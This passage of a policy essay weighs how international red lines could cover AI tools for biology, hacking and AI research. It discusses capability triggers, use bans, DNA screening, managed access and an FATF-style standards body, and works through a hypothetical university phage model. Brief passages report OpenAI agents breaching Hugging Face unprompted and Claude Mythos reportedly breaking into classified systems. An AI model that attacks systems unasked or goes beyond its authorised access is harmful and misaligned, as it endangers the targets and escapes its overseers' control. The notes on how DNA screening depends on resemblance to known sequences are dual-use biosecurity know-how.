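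| Task | National Academies' finding in 2025 | Newer evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing toxins and other simple molecules | Possible, but the harm would probably be local | Microsoft found that some AI-generated toxin sequences passed DNA suppliers' checks, and helped to reduce the weakness |
| Making an existing pathogen more dangerous | Tools could model some specific features, but lacked data | Kaelber thinks moderately skilled people can now make some dangerous changes with AI |
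| Designing a virus from scratch | No tool could do it | Sixteen phages worked, all closely related to known ones |

Kaelber agrees with the committee that AI cannot yet invent a wholly new virus. Their disagreement about whether it can modify existing ones matters more for policy, because a modified pathogen could be enough to start an epidemic. Some specialists are more sceptical than Kaelber and doubt that AI will add anything to what the best human virus designers can do. The tools also appear to remain unreliable. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of AI and biology by an American non-profit, reports that biological models still have difficulty predicting the effects of viral mutations and dealing with cases unlike their training data.

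The National Academies committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which a new ability or dataset would trigger a fresh assessment. One of its conditions was that models could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. A success rate of one in 19 may not count as "predictably", but it is close enough to justify the assessment. The strategy calls for an investigation rather than an automatic ban, which is sensible when the new viruses infect only bacteria.

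The findings on toxins also affect which tools red lines should cover. If the harm from an AI-designed toxin would stay local, a tool that designs toxins would probably fall below a threshold for mass harm, though criminal law should still apply to anyone who uses it to poison people.

### An index of biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out how many biological tools deserve concern. Their *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) covers eight kinds of tool, including programs for engineering proteins and designing vaccines. The researchers identified 1,131 tools, chose 57 of the most advanced, and rated each for misusable abilities, maturity and availability.

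RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and another 15 amber, meaning they should be examined case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. At least eight of the 13 red tools (more than 60%) were open-source.

The researchers selected the 57 tools for their advanced abilities, so these results don't show that a quarter of all biological AI is dangerous. Even in that group, about half needed no immediate action, which is a good argument against a worldwide rule covering all biological tools. The ratings help decide which tools to test next, but they don't prove that anyone could use the 13 red ones to make a weapon. Because availability contributes to the rating, a tool that anyone can download may get a worse rating than a more capable one that a company keeps private. Treaty drafters would have to decide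 whether to base a threshold on ability alone or also on whether the public can obtain the tool.

The index also helps show whether a small model could be dangerous enough to matter to a treaty based on training compute. Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and public data. The developers of the 1,131 tools work in 76 countries, and nobody can recall an open-source tool after its release. A compute limit high enough to spare ordinary research would therefore miss many of the tools that worry biologists.

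### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to vetted cybersecurity partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at hacking. According to NTI, existing tests of finding security flaws had become too easy for the model. It could also discover zero-day vulnerabilities in real software, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. No major AI company had withheld a model like this since OpenAI briefly held back GPT-2 in 2019. The fear about GPT-2 was largely speculative, whereas Mythos had already found real flaws.

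In Persuasion, Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If that is true, Mythos came close to meeting ControlAI's own legal definition of superintelligence, which concerns a system's power over a state's security services, even though few people would otherwise call it superintelligent.

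Anthropic's remedy suggests that it was mainly worried about who might use the model. Vetting customers keeps a model away from criminals, but it would do little to stop a model that attacked computers on its own, and giving such a model to security companies would have been reckless. The White House also focused on access, asking Anthropic not to let more organisations use Mythos. When Anthropic later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public, the government used export controls to bar access by foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models. It is hard to keep a model away from the wrong users, and unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos within days of the announcement.

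Still, autonomy was a large part of why the model's help was so valuable. To find an unknown flaw, a hacker has to read a great deal of code, guess where it might fail, test the guess and try again. A model that can do all this after one instruction could let one attacker do the work of a team. It is like a tool in that a person chooses the target, but it does most of the work itself, as an agent does. Mythos shows that a system can cross a threshold for hacking while obeying its user and remaining well short of superintelligence, so a red line limited to systems that escape human control would miss it. Because Mythos worked autonomously, it does not prove that a passive tool can cross such a threshold.

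The same skill can be dangerous whether or not someone directs the model to attack a particular victim. In the Hugging Face breach three months later, nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack that company. A criminal could also choose a victim and have a model like Mythos carry out the attack as instructed.

Some hacking tools are also passive. Security companies have long used programs that scan software for weaknesses and leave any further action to a person, and attackers use them too. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the example on hacking forbids the uncontrolled release of "cyberoffensive agents", while the example on weapons covers any AI system that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction. So a passive program could cross the line on weapons but not the one on hacking.

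The difference is reasonable as long as defenders can keep up. One version of the campaign's hacking example applies when zero-day flaws are systematically found and used faster than they are repaired. If attackers found 500 serious flaws a month in widely used software and its makers fixed 300, there would be 2,400 more open flaws after a year. A scanner that gave attackers this advantage would be dangerous even if a person carried out every attack. If the makers got the scanner first, they might fix the flaws before anyone exploited them, which is a good argument for giving defenders early access.

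### Tools that speed up AI research

An AI research tool that harms no one itself could still help someone build a system that can hurt people sooner. Researchers choose an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result. If a tool helps at any of these stages, they find better training methods sooner, and the next model can be a better research tool. This can speed up research even if people remain in charge of every stage. The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns that better AI programming could further accelerate AI progress, and METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to AI.

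A company could have an AI adviser that only proposes experiments and interprets the results. If the adviser chose experiments well enough, the company could get the same answers with half the computing power.

This would not make the company's research twice as fast. If experiments take up a share *s* of a project's time and the adviser halves the time they take, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/2)

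times faster. If experiments take half the time, the gain is about 1.3-fold, and if they take 80% of it, about 1.7-fold. The rest of the work limits the gain, much as the human overseer does in Branwen's example of the trading firm.

The gain could be smaller in practice, because methods that work in small experiments can fail in the largest training runs. Still, the company would have a large advantage over its rivals, and it could use the savings to run more experiments.

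The adviser in this example takes no action itself. A human researcher could read each proposed experiment, approve it and have a colleague run it, and the company would still save computing power. The adviser would be a tool in Karnofsky's original sense, yet it would bring superintelligence closer. A rule against AI that conducts research without human approval would not cover it.

But banning every tool that improves AI research would be a mistake. The same adviser could help a hospital train a better program for reading scans, or help safety researchers find out why a model deceives people. Its danger comes from many small improvements across a whole company rather than any single use. Governments would do better to monitor how fast AI progress is accelerating and restrict frontier development if it accelerates too fast. This would deal with the danger without requiring a regulator to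 classify every program a researcher consults.

### Physical steps still limit misuse

Someone has to make and test a design before it can infect anyone, and many designs fail. The National Academies committee concluded that biological tools do not necessarily make this physical work easier. Kaelber likewise says AI will not let people manufacture viruses without access to essential supplies.

Experiments with beginners support this reply. NTI describes a randomised trial in which language models, as of mid-2025, gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with a model completed more of their laboratory goals, but the study was too small to rule out chance. A third found that models helped a great deal with biology done on a computer. The results suggest that AI improved people's plans more than their laboratory skills. However,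 models have improved since then, and trials of chatbots with novices provide little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a specialised design tool.

Design tools can also reduce the amount of physical work without doing any of it. According to Kaelber, about one in a thousand designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025, so the average number of tests needed for one success fell from about a thousand to about two. Each test may be as hard as before, but a small team can now run enough of them. The phage researchers, who were designing complete genomes rather than single proteins, needed about 19 tests for each success. Needing fewer tests is good for medicine, but it also lowers one of the barriers to misuse.

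Automation may lower the barriers further. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design and run 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. Such laboratories can still do only a few kinds of work, and experts told NTI that these laboratories are less flexible than human researchers. But NTI thinks systems that design, test and retrain in a continuous cycle could remove the need for laboratory expertise within two to five years. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* concludes that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening".

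For now, physical barriers offer strong protection in chemistry, because new molecules do little to help an attacker with production or delivery. They offer much less protection against hacking. A hacker may need physical access to reach a computer that is cut off from the internet, but most valuable targets are online. In AI research, the main physical limit is the supply of chips, and a better AI adviser reduces the number of chips needed for each discovery. A treaty that relied on physical limits would therefore need regular checks on whether they still held.

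### Whether other controls are enough

If screening by DNA suppliers and limits on access can stop an attack, governments have less reason to ban the tool that designed it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on a RAND study that proposes nine kinds of protection and describes AI-assisted bioweapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable. That assessment is a good reason to prefer the least restrictive measure that works, but it does not show that existing measures are sufficient.

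The US government introduced new policies on dangerous biological research in July and on DNA orders in November. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the policy on DNA orders puts responsibility on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. The research policy does not generally prohibit purely computational research. A developer could therefore release a dangerous tool without breaking either policy, and a customer abroad could then look for a less careful supplier.

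Software companies can fix a flaw within days and send the fix to millions of computers, although many users are slow to install it, but nobody can do the same for the human immune system. Other controls can therefore replace a red line on hacking tools better than one on pathogen-design tools, provided defenders get enough warning. AI research has few such controls outside the companies themselves, because no supplier has a later chance to catch a dangerous discovery before someone uses it.

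### Whether the real danger is an agent using the tool

Specialised biological tools are difficult to use because a person has to choose the right program, prepare the data and interpret technical results, often without a graphical interface. A general AI agent could do much of this for them. If so, governments might control the agents and leave the specialised tools to scientists.

The Frontier Model Forum says that combining LLM agents with biological tools may create risks that neither technology poses to the same degree alone. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents and found that they could manage initial interactions with these tools. This is a modest result, and the researchers recommend testing whether agents can also produce good designs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that agents can use protein-design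 tools effectively, but not consistently.

Companies are now building these combinations deliberately. In April, OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, along with software that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. General models are also getting better at biology. According to NTI, Mythos solved 30% of the bioinformatics problems that a panel of experts could not. OpenAI and Anthropic judged that their latest models at the time could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not match expert assistance in creating new catastrophic weapons.

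The reply is convincing for beginners, who could do little with a specialised tool on their own, but much weaker for experts. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that she and her colleagues are worried about models trained on data that link a virus's genes to its dangerous traits, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude. Kaelber thinks that slowing frontier models would probably do less to prevent biological threats than to prevent cyberattacks, because chatbots are not the most important tools for biological design. A trained virologist with a specialised biological model may not need an agent, just as the drug designers of 2022 did not. ControlAI's test of whether a system can act "independently" would leave that model out.

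It can also be hard to tell which experts are dangerous. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The Congressional Research Service points out that they were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. The cases do show that scientists find general models useful for sensitive work.

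Controlling only the specialised tools would not be enough either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published papers and open-source software, or restore abilities that developers removed. A biological red line would therefore need to cover both specialised tools that give experts dangerous help and agents that could build or operate such tools for beginners.

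The reply is much stronger for hacking, because the most capable hacking tools are general agents. A red line on dangerous agents would cover most of the hacking risk, as long as it included agents like Mythos that attack only when a person tells them to. For AI research, the reply's strength depends on what governments want to prevent. A rule about agents could stop AI systems from building their successors without human involvement, but human researchers could still use an AI adviser to reach the same result more slowly.

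## Rules that reach dangerous tools without controlling all tools

Governments could restrict dangerous tools without regulating every program that translates text or reads scans. They could test systems for dangerous abilities, forbid certain acts, control the materials and data an attacker needs, or agree on standards that each country writes into its own law.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies to the developer of any system that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, whether the system acts on its own or only answers questions. It places no restrictions on other systems.

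OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its 2025 version, has two such levels for biology and chemistry:

- **High:** the model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat.
- **Critical:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat through connected equipment, without human intervention.

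OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at the High level and while developing one at the Critical level. Only the condition about connected equipment requires autonomy. A narrow design program could meet either of the other two, so negotiators who used this wording would not have to decide what counts as a tool.

For the High level, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools people had in 2021, before modern chatbots. The fixed date matters because if a treaty compared each model only with the previous one, the danger could keep growing without any model crossing the threshold. For example, if each year's best model multiplied a beginner's chance of success by 1.5, no model would double the chance compared with its predecessor, but after two years the chance would be 2.25 times what it was.

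It is difficult to measure how much a tool helps its users. Researchers can give one group the tool and another only the internet, then compare success rates. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% reliably, they need about 200 people in each group. For a specialised biological tool, the users who matter are trained virologists. It would be hard to recruit 400 of them, and they should not be asked to make a pathogen. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as asking the model to predict the effects of mutations that laboratories have already studied. A threshold based on these substitutes will stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

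### Who would test small developers

Large companies can pay for tests, and regulators know who they are. Tech Policy Press reports that in mid-2026 Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for every model above a threshold of training compute, but many biological tools would fall far below that threshold.

Small developers could test their own models, and most existing rules take this approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, India, Brazil and Kenya. It found 136 provisions on testing or checking general-purpose AI. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, thirty allow an independent tester, and only six are in binding law. A laboratory that wants to publish its model has a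 reason not to test it too hard, and it may not know how to look for misuse.

Government institutes would be better testers, but most would need new powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit.

The institutes also could not test every tool. If one team needed two weeks per tool, testing all 1,131 biological tools that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience identified would take more than 43 years. Testing the 57 they selected for closer study would take a little over two years, and testing the 13 they rated red would take six months. A sensible rule would therefore start with a short questionnaire covering, for example, whether the program generates genetic sequences and whether its training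 data included viruses that infect people. Only developers who gave worrying answers would have to submit their models.

The developers of those tools work in 76 countries, many of which have no testing institute. A treaty could let a developer in Peru use an institute in another member country, at the members' expense. Otherwise, the rule would either go unenforced in poorer countries or stop their scientists from publishing.

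### Banning the act instead of the software

The best-developed ban on use is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and policing.

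Chlorine shows how the criterion works. Water companies use it to make drinking water safe, and it is not on any of the convention's lists. When Syrian forces dropped it on people, it became a chemical weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains dangerous chemicals that industry makes in large amounts. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The schedules determine what states must declare and which factories inspectors visit, but the ban on chemical weapons also covers chemicals that are not listed. When Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in Britain in 2018, the attack was illegal even though the convention's members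 had not yet added Novichoks to Schedule 1.

A similar red line for AI would forbid anyone from using an AI system to develop a weapon of mass destruction. It would bind users, and also developers who built a system for that purpose. It would not restrict ordinary drug-discovery models, even though someone could redirect them to that use. For biology, much of this rule already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, however they produce them, and requires states to prevent such work on their territory. A new red line could state explicitly that the ban covers the use of AI and help police intervene at the design stage.

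The criterion would be harder to apply to software than to chemicals. A laboratory studying antidotes may need a few grams of nerve agent, while an army needs tonnes, so inspectors can infer a lot about the purpose from the quantity. A single copy of an AI model is enough for any purpose. The type of model can still help, since few people need one trained specifically to make viruses spread more easily. But a vaccine researcher might legitimately need to predict which mutations help a virus spread, so investigators would have to look for evidence of intent in the researcher's messages and purchases.

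A clear ban also does not guarantee obedience. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. Police may use these chemicals, but the convention forbids them as a method of warfare. The general purpose criterion makes clear why this use is a violation, but it has not stopped Russia.

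### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons also concern an act, namely letting a machine choose and attack a target without human intervention. The version in the Global Call for AI Red Lines would forbid deploying or using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. It would bind armed forces but would not restrict civilian drones or their software.

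This limit is sensible because the software has many other uses. Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, in drones that destroy themselves on impact (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026, *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*). A ban on Betaflight would stop hobbyists from flying but do little to stop an army from writing its own version.

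Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. Many delegations favour a two-part rule that would ban weapons nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. That would require agreement on how much human control is enough. An officer who studies a target for ten minutes before approving it has more control than one who approves fifty targets in the same time.

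Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, judged in 2022 that governments had been ineffectual at regulating such weapons (Trager 2022, in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*). The agreement in November to spend two more years developing an instrument is progress, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. Compliance with even a binding ban would be hard to verify, because a software update can let a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval attack without it. Armed groups would not sign the ban, and Righetti and Boulanin note that the Islamic State has used commercial drones and open-source software for almost a decade.

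### What twenty jurisdictions already forbid

National rules on AI also mostly concern use. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a harmful result however it comes about. About half of the prohibitions on use are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capability. None of the 127 includes a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

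The study attributes the pattern partly to legal history. Prohibitions are most common where they fit into existing criminal or online safety law, as with sexual images of children. They are rarest for the most dangerous abilities. The study found only one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking.

Those two figures make the gap look larger than it is. The researchers excluded military and national security rules, and generally left out laws that don't mention AI. Many countries already make it a crime to build a biological weapon or break into a computer by any means. But the laws they left out mostly punish the attacker, so it is still true that hardly any country forbids a developer to release a model with a stated level of dangerous ability.

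Negotiators would find little common wording to build on. Existing provisions on loss of control differ enough that a company could satisfy one and break another. The United Arab Emirates' ethics guidelines reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a working off switch, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should not proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

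Enforcement is also weak. Fifty-six per cent of the prohibitions specify no way to detect a breach, and the rest usually rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself. Absolute bans do worst, with 27 of 39 specifying no detection method. This is a serious problem for international red lines, which are supposed to be absolute.

### DNA screening, restricted data and managed access

Governments can also make misuse harder at points outside the model. Someone with a design for a virus still needs its DNA, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialised suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders does three things:

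1. It compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If there is a worrying match, an expert examines it.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA before deciding whether to make it.

Screening DNA orders binds suppliers and their customers but leaves design software unregulated. It works just as well whether the design came from an AI model, a textbook or a trained virologist. But it fails if even one competent supplier sells without checking, or if the customer owns a machine that makes DNA. Suppliers also have to check short pieces, not just whole genes, and ideally share information about suspicious orders, because a customer might split a genome among several companies.

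Screening has a more basic weakness because it relies on resemblance to known sequences. The first AI-designed phages were more than 90% similar to known ones, so screening should detect a dangerous virus designed to be that similar to a natural one. As models learn to produce less familiar designs, suppliers will need to predict what a sequence does, which is much harder than checking what it resembles.

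Restrictions on training data would apply earlier, before a model is trained. The most sensitive data come from experiments that link particular genetic changes to traits such as how easily a virus spreads. A rule could require laboratories to keep these data in secure systems and let approved researchers train models there. It would affect a small part of biology and wouldn't restrict models trained on other data. It would be most effective for unpublished data, because governments can't recall the many virus genomes already in public databases.

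The third control, managed access, applies to the finished model. Righetti and Boulanin, who write about robotics but draw on biology and AI, treat openness as a matter of degree. Developers can release a model in stages, publish a weaker version, leave dangerous details out of the paper, or give the full model only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI chose something like the last option for its biology model GPT-Rosalind, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos. Managed access restricts only the riskiest models, but it depends on careful checks and good security, and it does little to stop a trusted scientist with bad intentions.

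### Standards without a treaty

If each country adopted these controls separately, a developer or a DNA customer could go to the country with the weakest rules. In Foreign Affairs on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposed a new standard-setting organisation to prevent this. He argues that governments could create it within months through a declaration at a summit, but he sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development.

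His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks then charge customers in those countries more or stop dealing with them. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

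The AI organisation would work in much the same way:

1. Members agree on public standards. These could include a ban on developing models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and compulsory outside testing.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law.
3. The organisation reviews those laws and certifies the countries that meet the standards.
4. Members refuse to sell chips, cloud computing or their best models to countries that fail, and may refuse to import AI products from them.

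Governments therefore face sanctions if they fail to regulate, while national law binds the developers. Systems that the standards don't mention remain unrestricted. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) had already outlined this kind of certification. An essay in Fortune (2026) also supports the comparison with finance. It argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model because nuclear programmes belonged to states and had identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide.

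Trager is right that anyone can read a law without sending inspectors to California, but reading it doesn't show whether it works. FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had adequate rules against money laundering but that many were poor at enforcing them. The same problem would be likely with the AI rules that Schwab and colleagues studied, since only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. A good organisation would have to check that national testers had examined real models and stopped some of them.

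The comparison with finance is also weaker for small tools than for frontier models. Banks see the payments that pass through them, and cloud companies could likewise report very large training runs. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of Trager's article, says he hopes for a global register of computing power. But a cloud company may never notice a small biological model, and people can download a published model without going through an intermediary like a bank. Trager accepts that his scheme could not stop secret government programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

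Membership would be contentious. The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, and Trager would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, so either could block a standard. According to Brookings, AI executives have instead suggested a US-led body to the G7. China would be unlikely to accept that. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards organisation, says consensus has become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

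Other countries could start without the two powers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should jointly require testing and independent audits for access to their markets. This could influence companies that want to sell there, but it would give those countries no such leverage over a laboratory that gives its model away.

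### Chemical weapons inspectors and AI

For chemistry, governments already have an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. A working group of its scientific advisers finished a 124-page report on AI on 3 March 2026 (CBW Events, *OPCW institutional documents*). The group asked, among other things, which activities AI makes newly possible, what the signs of misuse are, and how the OPCW could use AI in its own work (OPCW (2026)). Campaigners had gone further in November 2025, calling on the OPCW's members to take proactive measures against threats from AI (Kiyaei and Roul (2025), *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

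The question about signs of misuse is the most useful one for a rule on tools, because if inspectors and companies agreed on what suspicious use of a chemistry model looks like, they could investigate particular users and leave other chemists alone. The OPCW can do this work under a treaty that nearly every country has joined and whose general purpose criterion already covers weapons that AI helped to design. But the OPCW's advisers can only recommend measures, and its mandate doesn't extend to viruses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectorate, although a small tool could do the most harm in biology.

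### One university's genome-design model

Suppose a university builds a model that designs phages to treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. The model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion letters of genetic code, so its training took

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 6 × 10²¹ operations,

or about eleven days on sixteen H100 chips at 40% of full speed. That is more than a thousand times below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The researchers left out viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and they want to publish the weights so that any hospital can use them.

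A trained virologist could download the model's weights, train it further on human viruses and order the DNA for a new pathogen. If the extra training took 1% of the original computation, a single chip could finish it in less than two days. It is uncertain whether the retrained model would be useful for making a pathogen, as it is for existing models.

| Design | What it could prevent | Cost to the university |
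| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability trigger | Publication, if testers find the model dangerous | A delay, and the open release if it fails |
| Use ban | Attacks by people who fear prison or whom police catch early | Almost nothing |
| DNA screening | Buying the pathogen's DNA from a careful supplier | Brief checks on its own orders |
| Restricted data | Retraining with the most sensitive measurements | Little, as it doesn't use them |
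| Managed access | Anonymous downloads | Servers, staff and some outside users |
| International standard | Publication from a country with no rules | Whatever national law requires |

A capability test would be of little use unless testers retrained the model as an attacker might, in a secure laboratory. They would also need to limit the effort they put into retraining, because with enough effort anyone can build a dangerous model from scratch. They should compare the result with what the virologist could do without the university's release. The original training cost only about $10,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour, so avoiding that expense would matter little. The virologist would gain more from the university's cleaned data and from not having to work out how to train such a model. If equally good models were already available to download, blocking this one would achieve very little.

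The university's ethics board might not notice the danger by itself. Righetti and Boulanin give an example of a common method that scores a risk's likelihood and severity from one to three and multiplies the two scores. An unlikely pandemic scores 1 × 3 = 3, the same as a likely but trivial misuse. A board that used this method would need a separate rule for catastrophes.

The use ban and DNA screening would let the university publish, and both would apply whichever model the virologist used. Neither would help much if the virologist had a DNA-making machine and did not fear arrest. Managed access would protect against strangers, but it would have greater drawbacks. Other scientists could no longer examine the weights freely, a small hospital abroad might not pass the checks, and the service might close when the grant ran out.

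An international standard would apply to the university mostly through national law. It would stop the virologist from finding a similar model, or a careless DNA supplier, in another country. But if the university's government failed the review, the researchers might lose access to cloud computing through no fault of their own. A fair standard would exempt small public-interest projects from that sanction, in keeping with the objections to coercion and unequal access.

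For this model, the least burdensome sensible arrangement would be a short test before publication, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. If retraining the model gave an expert no substantial new help, the university could publish the weights and leave the remaining risk to DNA screening and criminal law. If retraining did give substantial new help, the university could keep the weights on its own servers and still let doctors order phage designs.
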